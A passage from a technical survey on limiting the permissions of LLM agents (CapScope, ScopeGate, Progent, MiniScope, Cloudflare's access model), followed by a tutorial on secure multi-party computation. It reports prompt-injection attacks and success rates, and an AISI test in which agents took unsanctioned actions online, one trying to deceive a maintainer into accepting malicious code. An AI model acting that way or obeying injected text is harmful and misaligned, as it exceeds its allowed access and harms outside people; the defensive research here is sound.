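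Before any agent reads the project's files, a language model proposes the permissions the task will need, based on the developer's request and the list of file names. CapScope fixes these as an upper limit. When the coordinating agent delegates work, it requests permissions for the helper, and CapScope grants only those within the limit. CapScope then checks every tool call against the calling agent's permissions. It also splits compound shell commands into parts, so permission to run `pytest` doesn't extend to a second command attached to it.

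Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python repairs with the model Qwen3.5-Flash. They placed the attacker's instruction in five kinds of text, including documentation, source comments and test output, and ran each combination three times. The same team of agents worked under four kinds of policy:

| Policy | Attacks carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
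| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list made almost no difference, because the attacks used ordinary project operations. The comparison between CapScope and the shared policy is more informative, since in both cases permissions were tailored to the task before any hostile text was read. CapScope's separate permissions cut successful attacks from 33 under the shared policy to 3, without reducing the number of repairs. All three remaining attacks came through `AGENTS.md`, a file of project instructions that the agent loads automatically. Permissions can still be too broad for a helper's job, and hostile text can influence which ones the coordinating agent requests.

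In two of CapScope's seven failed repairs, the initial proposal left out permission to edit the file with the bug. In two others, the runner found the right fix but nobody passed it to the patcher. The last three had working code but ran out of time. The average time was longer partly because agents kept retrying blocked actions, which a person supervising them could have stopped. The test used one model and five small projects, so it provides little evidence about large changes, where predicting the necessary permissions would be harder.

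CapScope does not control what a permitted command does once it starts. When the runner calls `pytest`, project code runs with whatever access the process has. An attacker who can plant a test that prints a false message could usually plant one that changes the signing key instead, without needing to fool a model. Bouras and colleagues therefore still require a sandbox around the commands.

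## Deciding what to grant, and how granted limits have held up

Two of CapScope's repairs failed because the model that proposed permissions, before any agent started work, did not predict which file would need editing. Every capability system depends on a similar choice about what to grant, as when somebody sets the 200-euro limit that the purse enforces.

Suppose an employee tells her agent, "sort out my travel refund". Nobody could work out from that request everything the agent will need to access. It searches her mail and finds a message from the airline asking for a claim form and a receipt, so it needs access to her files and the airline's website. The form asks for a bank account, so the agent also needs her payroll details, or the expenses system if the company paid for the ticket.

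Giving an agent access to everything at the start brings back ambient authority, but an agent that gets only mail search can get no further than the airline's message. The agent also learns what other access it needs by reading text that strangers wrote. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Progent* that legitimate and hostile requests for more access arrive through the same channel.

### Rules that developers write in advance

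A developer could choose the tools once, for all refunds: search mail, read files, submit a claim. The frameworks that Mellafe Zuvic audited in June 2026 support this much, but by default they don't check whether the values in a call are approved. LangGraph looks up the tool by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. LlamaIndex does much the same. Stripe's toolkit adds a list of permitted actions and relies on keys with restricted powers, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplies. (Stripe's own servers may check more, which the audit could not cover.)

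An attacker's account number has the same form as anyone else's, so it passes these checks. The list of tools determines whether the agent can submit claims at all, but the model's output still controls which account each claim is paid to.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, checks every call against a policy that the operator writes. The tool must be on a list, restricted arguments must have approved values, and any amount must be under a ceiling. Some actions also need a key that prevents them from running twice. ScopeGate refuses any other call, including one that causes an error in the check. For the refund, the policy could name the employee's verified bank account as the only permitted destination. No part of the policy may come from a model, because text that misleads a model into proposing a bad call could also mislead it into approving one.

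In tests, ScopeGate refused 48 prepared bad calls. In another test, a model made 40 attempts and saw the reason for each refusal, and ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorised calls. It also allowed all 10 legitimate calls in a control test. A single author ran these small tests on his own system, but they exposed an error in an earlier version, which accepted NaN ("not a number") as an amount. Every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a rule that refuses amounts above a limit lets NaN through. The 200-euro purse has the same flaw if its amounts are floating-point numbers. After one payment of NaN, the remaining allowance would be NaN, and the purse would then accept a payment of any size.

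Such checks probably matter most for low-cost models. In a companion test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic disguised a harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 low-cost models attempted it 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. Rates varied widely within both groups.

Fixed rules suit an agent that only pays refunds to known accounts. They are harder to write for a request like "sort out my travel refund", because the developer would have to anticipate every airline, form and payer.

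### Policies that a model writes for each task

Progent has a language model write a policy for each request and revise it as the agent works. A policy consists of rules about tools and their arguments, and ordinary software checks every call against it. The refund might go like this:

1. From the employee's request, the policy model allows the agent to search her mail for the cancelled trip.
2. The agent finds the airline's message, and the policy model proposes adding file search and the claim form.
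3. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the two policies. The new one allows calls that the old one did not, so it needs approval.
4. The agent finds the receipt, and the policy model proposes restricting uploads to that one file. This only removes permissions, so it takes effect at once.

If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent applies a new policy P′ without approval only when

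> A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An update that removes one tool and adds another therefore needs approval too. This rule holds even if hostile text completely fools the policy model. It doesn't help if the initial policy was too broad, or if the person reviewing expansions approves a bad one.

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. In these tests Progent approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The results therefore reflect how rarely the policy model proposed a permission that an attacker could use, and the solver's guarantee contributed nothing to them.

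Shi and colleagues also found that fewer attacks succeeded when the system refused all expansions than when it approved them all. With the initial policy frozen, more attacks succeeded and the agent completed fewer tasks than with automatic approval, so some of the benefit comes from narrowing permissions during a task. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

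Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, but users may have to approve more than that figure suggests. The AgentDojo agents could always use non-sensitive, read-only tools, and in most of the benchmark's tasks an agent can plan its steps in advance. The refund can't be planned that way, and it needs a new permission at almost every step. The 6% is also a share of updates, not of tasks, and a long task can have many updates.

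### An attack aimed at the policy model

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's output could lead Progent to loosen its own limits. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They use "out-of-band" to describe defences that check an agent's actions from outside the model, including Progent, CaMeL and FIDES.

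They were concerned that most results for these defences come from attacks written before the defence existed. Researchers had earlier tested twelve defences that work on the model or its input, most of which had reported almost no successful attacks. Attackers who knew how each defence worked got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Repetition helps attackers too. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, which Narisetty and colleagues cite, show attack success rising from 4.7% after one attempt to 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. (Independent attempts would have reached 99% by then, so some situations must be much harder to attack than others.)

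In their own test, Narisetty and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and Progent's policy model. They paired the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings with every attack for that setting. They ran each pair three times: without a defence, with Progent against the benchmark's standard attack, and with Progent against an adapted attack designed to make the policy model permit the harmful action.

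| Setting | Attack success: no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack | Tasks completed: no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.0% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% | 27.1% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

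The adapted attack did no better on average than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that it was weak because making the harmful request sound innocent to the policy model also made it less compelling to the agent. They did not try optimising the attack text automatically, or an attack that uses only calls the policy already permits. The second omission matters more for the refund, because there the agent must be allowed to send private documents to somebody.

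The agent completed far fewer tasks with Progent. In the office setting, Progent halved the number of tasks the agent finished, although no attack had succeeded there even without it. Shi and colleagues found no comparable drop with GPT-4o, so much of the loss may come from a small model writing poor policies. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds its own tools on this approach, and they describe their results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed.

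### The smallest set of permissions for a plan

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, calculate the permissions instead of asking a model to choose them. The agent submits a plan that lists the calls it intends to make. MiniScope takes from each service's public documentation which OAuth scopes permit which calls, and solves this problem:

> choose scopes with the lowest total cost, such that at least one chosen scope permits each call in the plan

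The cost of a scope is the number of different calls it permits. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the best answer, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, more than one branch of the scope hierarchy permits 24 of the 37 calls. As a made-up example, suppose the refund requires the agent to read the trip's calendar entry and the calendar's time zone, and the service offers three scopes:

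| Scope | Calls it permits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | Read an entry, plus two others | 3 |
| Settings | Read the time zone, plus two others | 3 |
| Overview | Read an entry, read the time zone, plus two others | 4 |

The narrowest scopes for the two calls are Entries and Settings, which together permit six calls. Overview covers both calls and permits four in total, so MiniScope would choose it.

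That works only if the agent knows about both calls at the start. If it learns later that it needs the time zone, MiniScope keeps what the user has already granted and adds the smallest scope that covers the new call. Settings permits three calls and Overview permits four, so MiniScope adds Settings. The agent ends up with six permitted calls when four would have been enough, even though each request was as small as possible when it was made.

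The answer also depends on what is being minimized. Counting calls treats deleting a message the same as reading a label, although developers can choose a different measure. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the best solution is unique. If a plan could be completed with access to either contacts or the calendar, and both options score the same, the principle of least privilege doesn't determine which to grant.

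Zhu and colleagues also gave five language models the same documentation and plans and asked them for the minimal permissions. The commercial models agreed with MiniScope in 70% to 83% of cases and the open models in 20% to 34%. When the commercial models were wrong, they usually granted too much, which rarely stops a task but gives an attacker more to use. On tasks involving several applications, GPT-5's choices permitted 1.12 times as many calls as MiniScope's, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 1.47 times as many. Newer models may do better, but MiniScope adds only 1% to 6% to the running time, so there is little reason to use a model for this calculation.

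Zhu and colleagues also applied their method to products in use, the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail. Six requested more permissions than their advertised actions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised as read-only, but its permissions covered 50 calls, including ones that change and delete mail, when 32 would have been enough. Claude's Google Drive connector had an optional permission to change and delete files. These findings date from December 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since. *SkillScope* (2026) examined "skills", packages of instructions and code that people add to agents, and confirmed excessive privileges in 6,590 of 68,312, or about one in ten. Its restrictions cut the excessive actions by 88.56% and still let legitimate tasks finish.

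MiniScope calculates the smallest set of permissions the agent's plan needs, but the agent may have written that plan after reading a hostile message. If the message leads the agent to include deleting the airline's mail in its plan, MiniScope will correctly calculate the minimum access needed for deletion. It then asks the user to approve that access, and the user has to notice that a refund doesn't require deleting anything.

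### Asking the user

Products differ in how often they request the user's permission. According to Zhu and colleagues, Claude prompts the user before every call to a tool server that the user has added, while OpenAI's Codex does so only for actions it classes as high-risk, such as using the network. Ready-made connectors request permission once, when the user links the account. People who build their own agents often grant full access and never see a prompt. MiniScope itself offers the choices familiar from phones: allow once, allow for this session, always allow, or refuse.

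To estimate the burden, Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of requests to a Gmail agent. MiniScope required confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how the simulated user tended to answer. A simulated user who always chose "always allow" saw no more prompts after the first few requests, by which time the agent had every permission it had requested.

Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, argues that frequent questions make approval worthless. Most requests are harmless, so people learn to click "approve" without reading, and then do the same when a request is dangerous. His example is Windows User Account Control, which asked for confirmation so often that users stopped paying attention. He offers no measurements for agents, but the concern is plausible. Progent's perfect score with human review depends on a careful reviewer, and an employee may no longer be careful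 by her ninetieth question.

Broader permissions reduce the number of questions users face, because one approval covers a whole group of call types. One of MiniScope's simulated users faced a quarter as many questions as under a system with a separate permission for each type of call. But once the employee lets the agent send mail to the airline, the agent can send any message to anyone. Zhu and colleagues could limit the approval to one recipient, but they left this optional because they feared overwhelming users.

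Permissions also tend to outlast their purpose. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call from maintaining least privilege for as long as a grant lasts. Every call the agent makes for the refund could be legitimate, yet the agent could still have access to the payroll system a month later.

Surapani and colleagues recommend that tests of such systems measure legitimate calls refused and the burden on users, as well as attacks prevented. So far, Progent's tests cover attacks and completed tasks, and MiniScope's cover permissions, questions and speed. Neither set of tests shows how many more tasks an agent would finish for each extra permission, which the employee's company would need to know to choose a sensible limit.

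### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

*The Agent Access Model*, written by Silverlock for Cloudflare, which sells network and computing services, proposes a way to make fewer access decisions while work is in progress. A person approves a template for each type of task in advance. When a task starts, the system grants the agent only the access that the template allows and that the person who started the task also has, subject to any further rules from the data's owners. This access is the task's ceiling, and it expires when the task ends. Nobody can raise the ceiling while the task is running, even with approval. An agent that needs more access has to stop, and somebody has to authorise a new task in a fresh environment.

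The limits can also tighten. When an agent requests protected data, a component called the Trust Ratchet first removes permissions that could leak it, such as contacting outside websites. It holds back the data until every component that enforces the limits has confirmed the change. In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers and sends a summary to the finance team. A ledger entry contains an instruction to send the account history to the processor's support desk. The agent tries to obey but can't, because it lost access to the support desk before it received the report.

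The refund fits this model less easily. Once the agent has read the employee's bank details, the ratchet might block all outside websites, including the airline's, even though the airline needs those details. The template would have to include an operation for sending a claim to that airline, with fixed fields and no room for free text. A company might write such a template for a task its staff do every week, but probably not for every one-off errand.

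To improve the templates over time, the system would review logs and propose removing permissions that successful tasks never used, or adding some that tasks repeatedly lacked. A person would have to approve each change, which would apply only to later tasks. Silverlock warns that repeated refusals don't prove a permission is necessary, because an attacker can cause them on purpose, and that an unused permission may be there for a rare emergency. He reports no tests of the whole model.

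Everything so far assumes that the agent acts for one person. Silverlock thinks serving several users is much harder and doubts that anyone can build a complete solution today. His example is a shared agent that serves Alice, who may see revenue figures, and Bob, who may not. The agent summarises a discussion using a document that only Alice can read, and then Bob asks it a question. If the agent draws on everything it has read, it may reveal the figures, but if it is limited to what both users may see, it becomes less useful to Alice. Storing answers to save time is also risky, because an answer prepared for Alice may later go to Bob.

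Silverlock suggests labeling the data, as FIDES does, and checking the labels against the permissions of whoever is asking. The system could not rely on the language model to carry those labels over into the text it writes. For now, his design avoids the problem by fixing a single set of permissions before each task begins, so an agent serving several users must either work separately for each or use only the access they all share.

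### Access wider than the task

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute, or AISI, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. The same access let them contact strangers and publish material without having to break out of anything. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

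About 8% of runs went wrong, but this rate is a poor guide to ordinary agents because AISI had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure what they could do. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* lists other causes that AISI identified: nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, nobody was monitoring the runs live, and the tasks were almost impossible, which may have encouraged unusual methods.

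A list of approved websites would have only partly solved the problem. Some of the activity took place on GitHub, where people download software but also publish it and write to each other, so a suitable grant would have had to allow the downloads and block the rest. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also breached the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. In general, an agent's reach includes whatever the services it is allowed to contact can do.

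AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, AISI reported that it had tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests. It was then able to resume most of its evaluations.

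## Secure multi-party computation: computing on inputs nobody reveals

If the two companies trusted the same broker, the purchasing agent could find out whether a deal is possible without making counter-offers that reveal its secret limit of 42 euros a valve. It would tell the broker 42, the supplier's agent would tell the broker 37, and the broker would announce that a deal is possible and forget both numbers. Secure multi-party computation lets the two agents get the same answer without a broker and without revealing their numbers to each other.

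Andrew Yao introduced the idea in 1982 with the example of two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing anything else about their wealth. It remained mostly theoretical for about twenty years. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) calls Fairplay (2004) the first notable general-purpose system. Fairplay took more than seven seconds to find the median of two sorted lists of ten numbers each. Protocols have since become over 100,000 times faster.

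### The ideal broker

Cryptographers define security by comparing a protocol with an ideal world in which a completely trusted party collects the inputs, computes the result and hands it out. The protocol is secure if an attacker can achieve nothing against it that they could not also achieve in the ideal world. An alternative would be to list everything that must not happen, such as the supplier learning the buyer's limit or changing the result, but Evans and colleagues object that nobody could tell when such a list was complete.

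Semi-honest parties follow the protocol but try to learn more from what they receive. A party's "view" is its own input, the random numbers it used and all the messages that reached it. The definition requires a program called a simulator, which gets only the inputs and results of the corrupt parties and has to invent views for them. It then compares two collections of data:

> Real: the corrupt parties' actual views, and everyone's outputs
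>
> Ideal: the simulator's invented views, and everyone's outputs

The protocol is secure against semi-honest parties if no feasible computation can tell these apart with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. This must hold for all inputs and for every group of corrupt parties the protocol is meant to withstand.

In the valve purchase, the supplier's agent knows its own minimum of 37 and learns that a deal is possible. If a program given only those two facts can produce messages just like the ones the agent received, then the agent can't have learned anything more from the real messages.

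Malicious parties can send anything, so it's no longer clear what their "input" is. The simulator has to find an input that would have had the same effect in the ideal world. The comparison also covers the honest parties' results. A malicious supplier facing a secure protocol can choose a strange input or stop early, but no other attack will work.

The definition also rules out attacks that a list might have missed. Lindell (2021) mentions in *Secure Multiparty Computation* that with some encryption schemes, a bidder can turn a rival's encrypted bid of $100 into an encrypted bid of $101 without learning either number. This can't happen in the ideal world, because everyone submits an input before anyone receives a result, so a secure protocol has to prevent it too.

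### When most of the parties may be dishonest

What a protocol can guarantee depends on how many parties may be corrupt. Lindell summarises the main results for n parties, of which up to t are malicious:

| Corrupt parties | What is possible for any function |
|---|---|
| t < n/3 | Inputs stay private, results are correct, and every honest party gets its result |
| t < n/2 | The same, if the parties also have a channel that delivers identical messages to everyone |
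| t ≥ n/2 | Inputs stay private and no honest party accepts a wrong result, but some may get no result |

A negotiation between two agents belongs in the last row, because one corrupt party out of two is half. One agent has to receive the final message first. If that is the supplier's agent, it can learn that the buyer would pay at least 37 euros and then disconnect before the buyer's agent gets the result. Protocols for this setting usually guarantee only "security with abort", which allows this.

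A third participant can create an honest majority. Evans and colleagues describe a Danish auction of sugar-beet contracts, widely considered the first commercial use of MPC. Farmers did not want to reveal their costs to Danisco, Denmark's only sugar-beet processor. Danisco, the farmers' association and a group of researchers each ran one part of the computation. Using three parties allowed faster methods than using two, but everyone had to trust that no two of the three would collude.

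### Splitting numbers into shares

Many protocols begin by splitting each input into secret shares. In additive sharing, the simplest method, the shares add up to the secret. The example here uses arithmetic modulo 101, in which numbers run from 0 to 100 and then start again at 0, so 67 + 39 = 106 becomes 5.

Suppose the buyer's agent has the secret x = 5 and the supplier's agent has the secret y = 7. The buyer's agent picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 67, and keeps it. It sends the supplier's agent the difference, 5 − 67 = −62, which is 39 modulo 101. The supplier's agent likewise splits 7 into 88, which it keeps, and 20, which it sends to the buyer's agent.

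The supplier learns nothing about the secret from the 39. The secret could still be any number from 0 to 100, because each possibility matches exactly one value of the buyer's random share, and those values are all equally likely. This holds however much computing power the supplier has.

To add the two secrets, each agent adds its own shares. The buyer's agent gets 67 + 20 = 87, and the supplier's gets 39 + 88 = 127, which is 26 modulo 101. These results are shares of 12, because 87 + 26 = 113, which is 12 modulo 101. Neither agent has to send a message. Multiplying a shared number by a public one is just as easy.

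### Multiplying with a Beaver triple

Multiplying two shared numbers is harder, because the product of two sums contains terms that mix the buyer's shares with the supplier's. Donald Beaver found an efficient solution in 1992. Before the agents have any inputs, they obtain shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c = ab. Neither agent knows a, b or c. In this example, a = 3, b = 4 and c = 12.

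The agents subtract the random numbers from their secrets and open the results, which means that they tell each other their shares of d = x − a and e = y − b. They can then use this identity:

> xy = (a + d)(b + e) = c + d·b + e·a + d·e

Since d and e are now public, each agent can compute its share of the right-hand side by itself. The last term, d·e, is entirely public, so only one agent, here the buyer's, adds it.

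| Value | Buyer's share | Supplier's share | Total modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 67 | 39 | 5 |
| y | 20 | 88 | 7 |
| a | 50 | 54 | 3 |
| b | 91 | 14 | 4 |
| c | 40 | 73 | 12 |
| d = x − a (opened) | 17 | 86 | 2 |
| e = y − b (opened) | 30 | 74 | 3 |
| xy | 75 | 61 | 35 |

The buyer's last share is 40 + 2·91 + 3·50 + 2·3 = 378, which is 75 modulo 101. The supplier's is 73 + 2·14 + 3·54 = 263, which is 61 modulo 101. The two shares add up to 136, which is 35 modulo 101, the same as 12 + 8 + 9 + 6.

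Opening d = 2 does not reveal x to the supplier. If x were 40, a would be 38 and d would still be 2. Every possible x matches exactly one value of a, and the supplier's share of a does not indicate which one is right. The buyer knows x, so it can now work out that a is 3. But this doesn't help it find y, because b still hides y in the same way.

The agents must use each triple only once. If the same a also masked a second input of 9, they would open 6, and the difference between 6 and 2 would reveal that the two inputs differ by 4. They should also keep the product in shares if it is only a step in a longer calculation, because a buyer who sees 35 can divide it by 5 to find the other input.

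So far, the protocol protects only against semi-honest parties. Suppose the supplier's agent announces 87 instead of 86 as its share of d. Both agents then use d = 3, and the product comes out as 42 instead of 35, an error the buyer's agent cannot detect.

The SPDZ family of protocols detects such lies with a random key, Δ, of which each agent holds only a share. For every shared value v, the agents also hold shares of Δ·v. After opening v, each agent uses its shares to compute a check number, and the two check numbers add up to zero if v is correct. Before revealing its check number, each agent sends a commitment, a short value that fixes the number without revealing it, so neither can adapt its number to the other's. Changing d by 1 changes the total by Δ, so a cheater would have to guess Δ to hide the change. Modulo 101, a guess would succeed about once in a hundred attempts, so real protocols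 use far larger numbers.

### Garbled circuits and homomorphic encryption

Yao's own method, the garbled circuit, works on bits. Any fixed calculation, including a comparison of two prices, can be written as a circuit of simple gates such as AND and XOR. One agent, the garbler, picks two random keys for every wire, one for 0 and one for 1. For an AND gate, it encrypts an output key under each of the four pairs of input keys. The pair for 1 and 1 unlocks the output key for 1, and the other three pairs unlock the one for 0. The garbler shuffles the four encrypted keys and sends them to the other agent, the evaluator.

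The evaluator needs one key for each input bit. The garbler sends the keys for its own bits. For the evaluator's bits, the two parties use oblivious transfer, a protocol that lets the evaluator pick one of two keys without learning the other, and without the garbler learning which one it picked. The evaluator can then unlock one entry per gate. It never knows whether an intermediate key means 0 or 1, and only the final keys come with a list of their meanings.

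A malicious garbler could send a circuit that outputs the evaluator's secret price. In one common defence, called cut-and-choose, the garbler prepares many copies of the circuit, and the evaluator opens and checks a random selection before evaluating the rest.

Homomorphic encryption lets a machine compute on data that it cannot read. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (Jandali, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its four operations: generating a pair of keys, encrypting, decrypting and evaluating. Evaluating applies a function to encrypted inputs and produces an encrypted result. For example, a server can multiply encryptions of 5 and 7 to get an encryption of 35, then send it to the owner of the decryption key. Craig Gentry published the first scheme for arbitrary calculations in 2009.

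In its basic form, homomorphic encryption suits a single data owner who rents someone else's computer. Several owners can split the decryption key so that they can read the result only together. Homomorphic encryption needs less communication than secret sharing but much more computation. The two methods also combine well, as in the original version of SPDZ, which used a limited form of homomorphic encryption to produce its triples.

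### Rounds, communication and non-linear operations

With additive shares, additions cost almost nothing, while every multiplication requires the parties to exchange messages. Multiplications that don't depend on each other can share a round of messages, but a chain of twenty needs twenty rounds. A garbled circuit needs only a few rounds however long the calculation is, in exchange for sending a table for most gates. (XOR gates are nearly free.)

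Communication rounds add the most delay when the machines are far apart. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) measures the time needed to check that opened values are genuine, which takes two round trips. On a local network, a small check took about 0.1 milliseconds. On a wide-area network with 70-millisecond round trips, every check needed at least 140 milliseconds, however little data it involved. Checking 65,536 values together took only slightly longer, so batching as many checks as possible saves time.

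Price negotiations require comparisons, which are particularly awkward with secret sharing. Sums wrap around at 101, so the shares 67 and 39 add up to only 5, and you can't judge the size of the total from the size of the shares. To tell which of two numbers is larger, the parties generally have to convert the shared number into shared bits or do something equally laborious.

In *Efficient Multi-Party Secure Comparison over Different Domains with Preprocessing Assistance*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) report that, once the inputs are known, a comparison takes 44 rounds with a 2006 protocol and two with their own. At 70 milliseconds a round, that would be about 3 seconds and 0.14 seconds respectively. The protocols make different assumptions, though. Theirs relies on a dealer who prepares random material, such as Beaver triples, in advance and must not collude with anyone. In the example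 above, if the dealer told the supplier that a = 3, the supplier could add the opened d = 2 and recover x = 5.

Without a dealer, the parties have to prepare this material themselves. Wang and colleagues report that, for comparisons, the preparation can take dozens of times as much work as the calculation itself. An agent could do the preparation overnight, before it has anything to negotiate.

In *SoK*, De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) compared protocols on four common tasks and found that none was best overall. Secret sharing of ordinary numbers suits long sums and matrix multiplication, while bit-based methods suit comparisons. A slower network can change which protocol is fastest. Resource use often grows faster than the number of parties, so they recommend the smallest group that meets everyone's trust requirements.

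### What the answer gives away

The ideal broker hides everything except the result, but the result alone can reveal an input. In Lindell's example, two people compute their average salary, and each can then find the other's salary by doubling the average and subtracting their own. In 2017 the Boston Women's Workforce Council used MPC to compute statistics on 166,705 employees of 114 companies. With that many contributors, an average reveals little about any one of them unless nearly all the others pool their data.

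A price can also reveal a private input. If the two agents agree to split the difference between their limits, the protocol outputs 39.50 euros. The buyer, whose own limit is 42, can double this and subtract 42 to get the supplier's minimum of 37. Townsend and Zhang (2022) design an auction without an auctioneer in *Innovative financial designs utilizing homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation*. With two bidders it has the same problem, because each can work out the other's bid from the difference between the bids.

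The agents could reveal less by computing only whether an offer meets the supplier's minimum. But a buyer who can repeat the question will soon find the answer anyway. Suppose the supplier's secret floor for a crate of valves is a whole number of euros between 0 and 1,023, in this case 613. The buyer always offers an amount that splits the remaining possibilities in half:

| Run | Offer | Meets the floor? | Floor must be in | Possibilities left |
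|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 511 | No | 512–1,023 | 512 |
| 2 | 767 | Yes | 512–767 | 256 |
| 3 | 639 | Yes | 512–639 | 128 |
| 4 | 575 | No | 576–639 | 64 |
| 5 | 607 | No | 608–639 | 32 |
| 6 | 623 | Yes | 608–623 | 16 |
| 7 | 615 | Yes | 608–615 | 8 |
| 8 | 611 | No | 612–615 | 4 |
| 9 | 613 | Yes | 612–613 | 2 |
| 10 | 612 | No | 613 | 1 |

Ten runs are always enough, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The buyer followed the protocol every time, and a trustworthy broker would have given the same ten answers. Better cryptography can't fix this, so the supplier has to change which questions it answers or how it answers them.

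It could limit the number of runs. After three offers chosen this way, 128 possibilities remain. But an honest buyer who starts low may run out of offers before reaching an acceptable price. The limit also has to apply to the company behind the agent, or the company could start ten agents and have each make one offer.

Another option is to add noise. If the protocol gives a wrong answer at random 10% of the time, all ten answers will be right in only about 35% of searches. The buyer can raise this to about 92% by asking each question five times and taking the majority answer, but that takes 50 runs, so noise works best together with a limit on runs. Noise also harms honest trade, because a false "no" loses a sale and a false "yes" can commit the supplier to a price below its floor. A simpler kind of noise is to raise the floor once by a random amount, say to 630, and use that figure in every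 run. The buyer's search then finds 630, and the supplier loses any buyer who would have paid between 613 and 629.

### Inputs that are lies

The buyer's ten offers were also false in a sense, since it did not intend to pay most of them. MPC allows this because people could lie to the ideal broker too. Lindell points out that if two people compare salaries, one can enter the highest possible number, then follow the protocol honestly and "win".

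Commitments prevent the buyer's agent from lying by entering different limits in different runs. The agent commits to its limit before the first run, and the protocol checks in every run that the input matches the commitment, so repeating the run produces the same answer. The check adds work to each run, and the agent can no longer raise its offer when its owner approves a higher price. The agent could also commit to a false limit at the start.

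Making accepted offers binding would discourage the search in the table, because the buyer would have had to pay 767 euros after the second run. A buyer could still start at zero and raise the offer one euro at a time until the supplier accepted, so the supplier would also need to limit the number of runs.

Lindell suggests signed inputs for facts that someone else can vouch for. An employer could sign a salary figure, or a bank an account balance, and the protocol would check the signature without revealing the number. Depending on the protocol, this can add considerable overhead. A signed balance could show the supplier that the buyer has 50,000 euros to spend, but not that 42 euros is the most the buyer would pay. Only the buyer's own company could sign that figure, and it has a reason to understate it.

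## Multi-party computation for agents: joint decisions, split keys and private model inference

An MPC protocol computes a fixed function on inputs that the parties chose beforehand, whereas agents usually deal with each other in open-ended conversation. *Loyal Agents* (2026) draws this contrast and proposes training models to keep their owners' secrets in conversation. Such training can improve a model's behaviour, but it doesn't provide MPC's guarantees.

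MPC is still useful to agents where part of the work has a fixed form. An agent can call a protocol as a tool to answer one precise question. A company can split a signing key so that its agent cannot pay alone. Several servers can also run the language model together without any of them reading the prompt, though this takes far more computing resources.

### Joint decisions on structured data

Suppose the purchasing agent has a tool that compares the buyer's limit with the supplier's minimum. The model decides when to call the tool, and ordinary software handles the shares. The figure of 42 euros should go directly from the finance program into the protocol, because if the model saw it, the model could still reveal it in a message.

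AgentCrypt, a system from the bank J.P. Morgan, divides the work in a similar way, although it uses encryption instead of MPC. Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCrypt*, first described four levels of protection, with a fully encrypted database at the top. The current version has three and makes that database an option:

- *Level 1*: agents exchange plain data.
- *Level 2*: an agent chooses which database cells to fetch, and the fetching tool encrypts each cell before the agent receives it.
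- *Level 3*: an agent computes on the data, and a wrapper of ordinary software encrypts the result.

The encryption is identity-based. Any text, such as "Aaron's manager", can serve as a public key, and a central authority gives the matching private key to whoever holds that role. In one example, an assistant should send Aron's salary to his manager, Alice, but fetches Aaron's by mistake. Alice receives a ciphertext that only Aaron's manager can decrypt.

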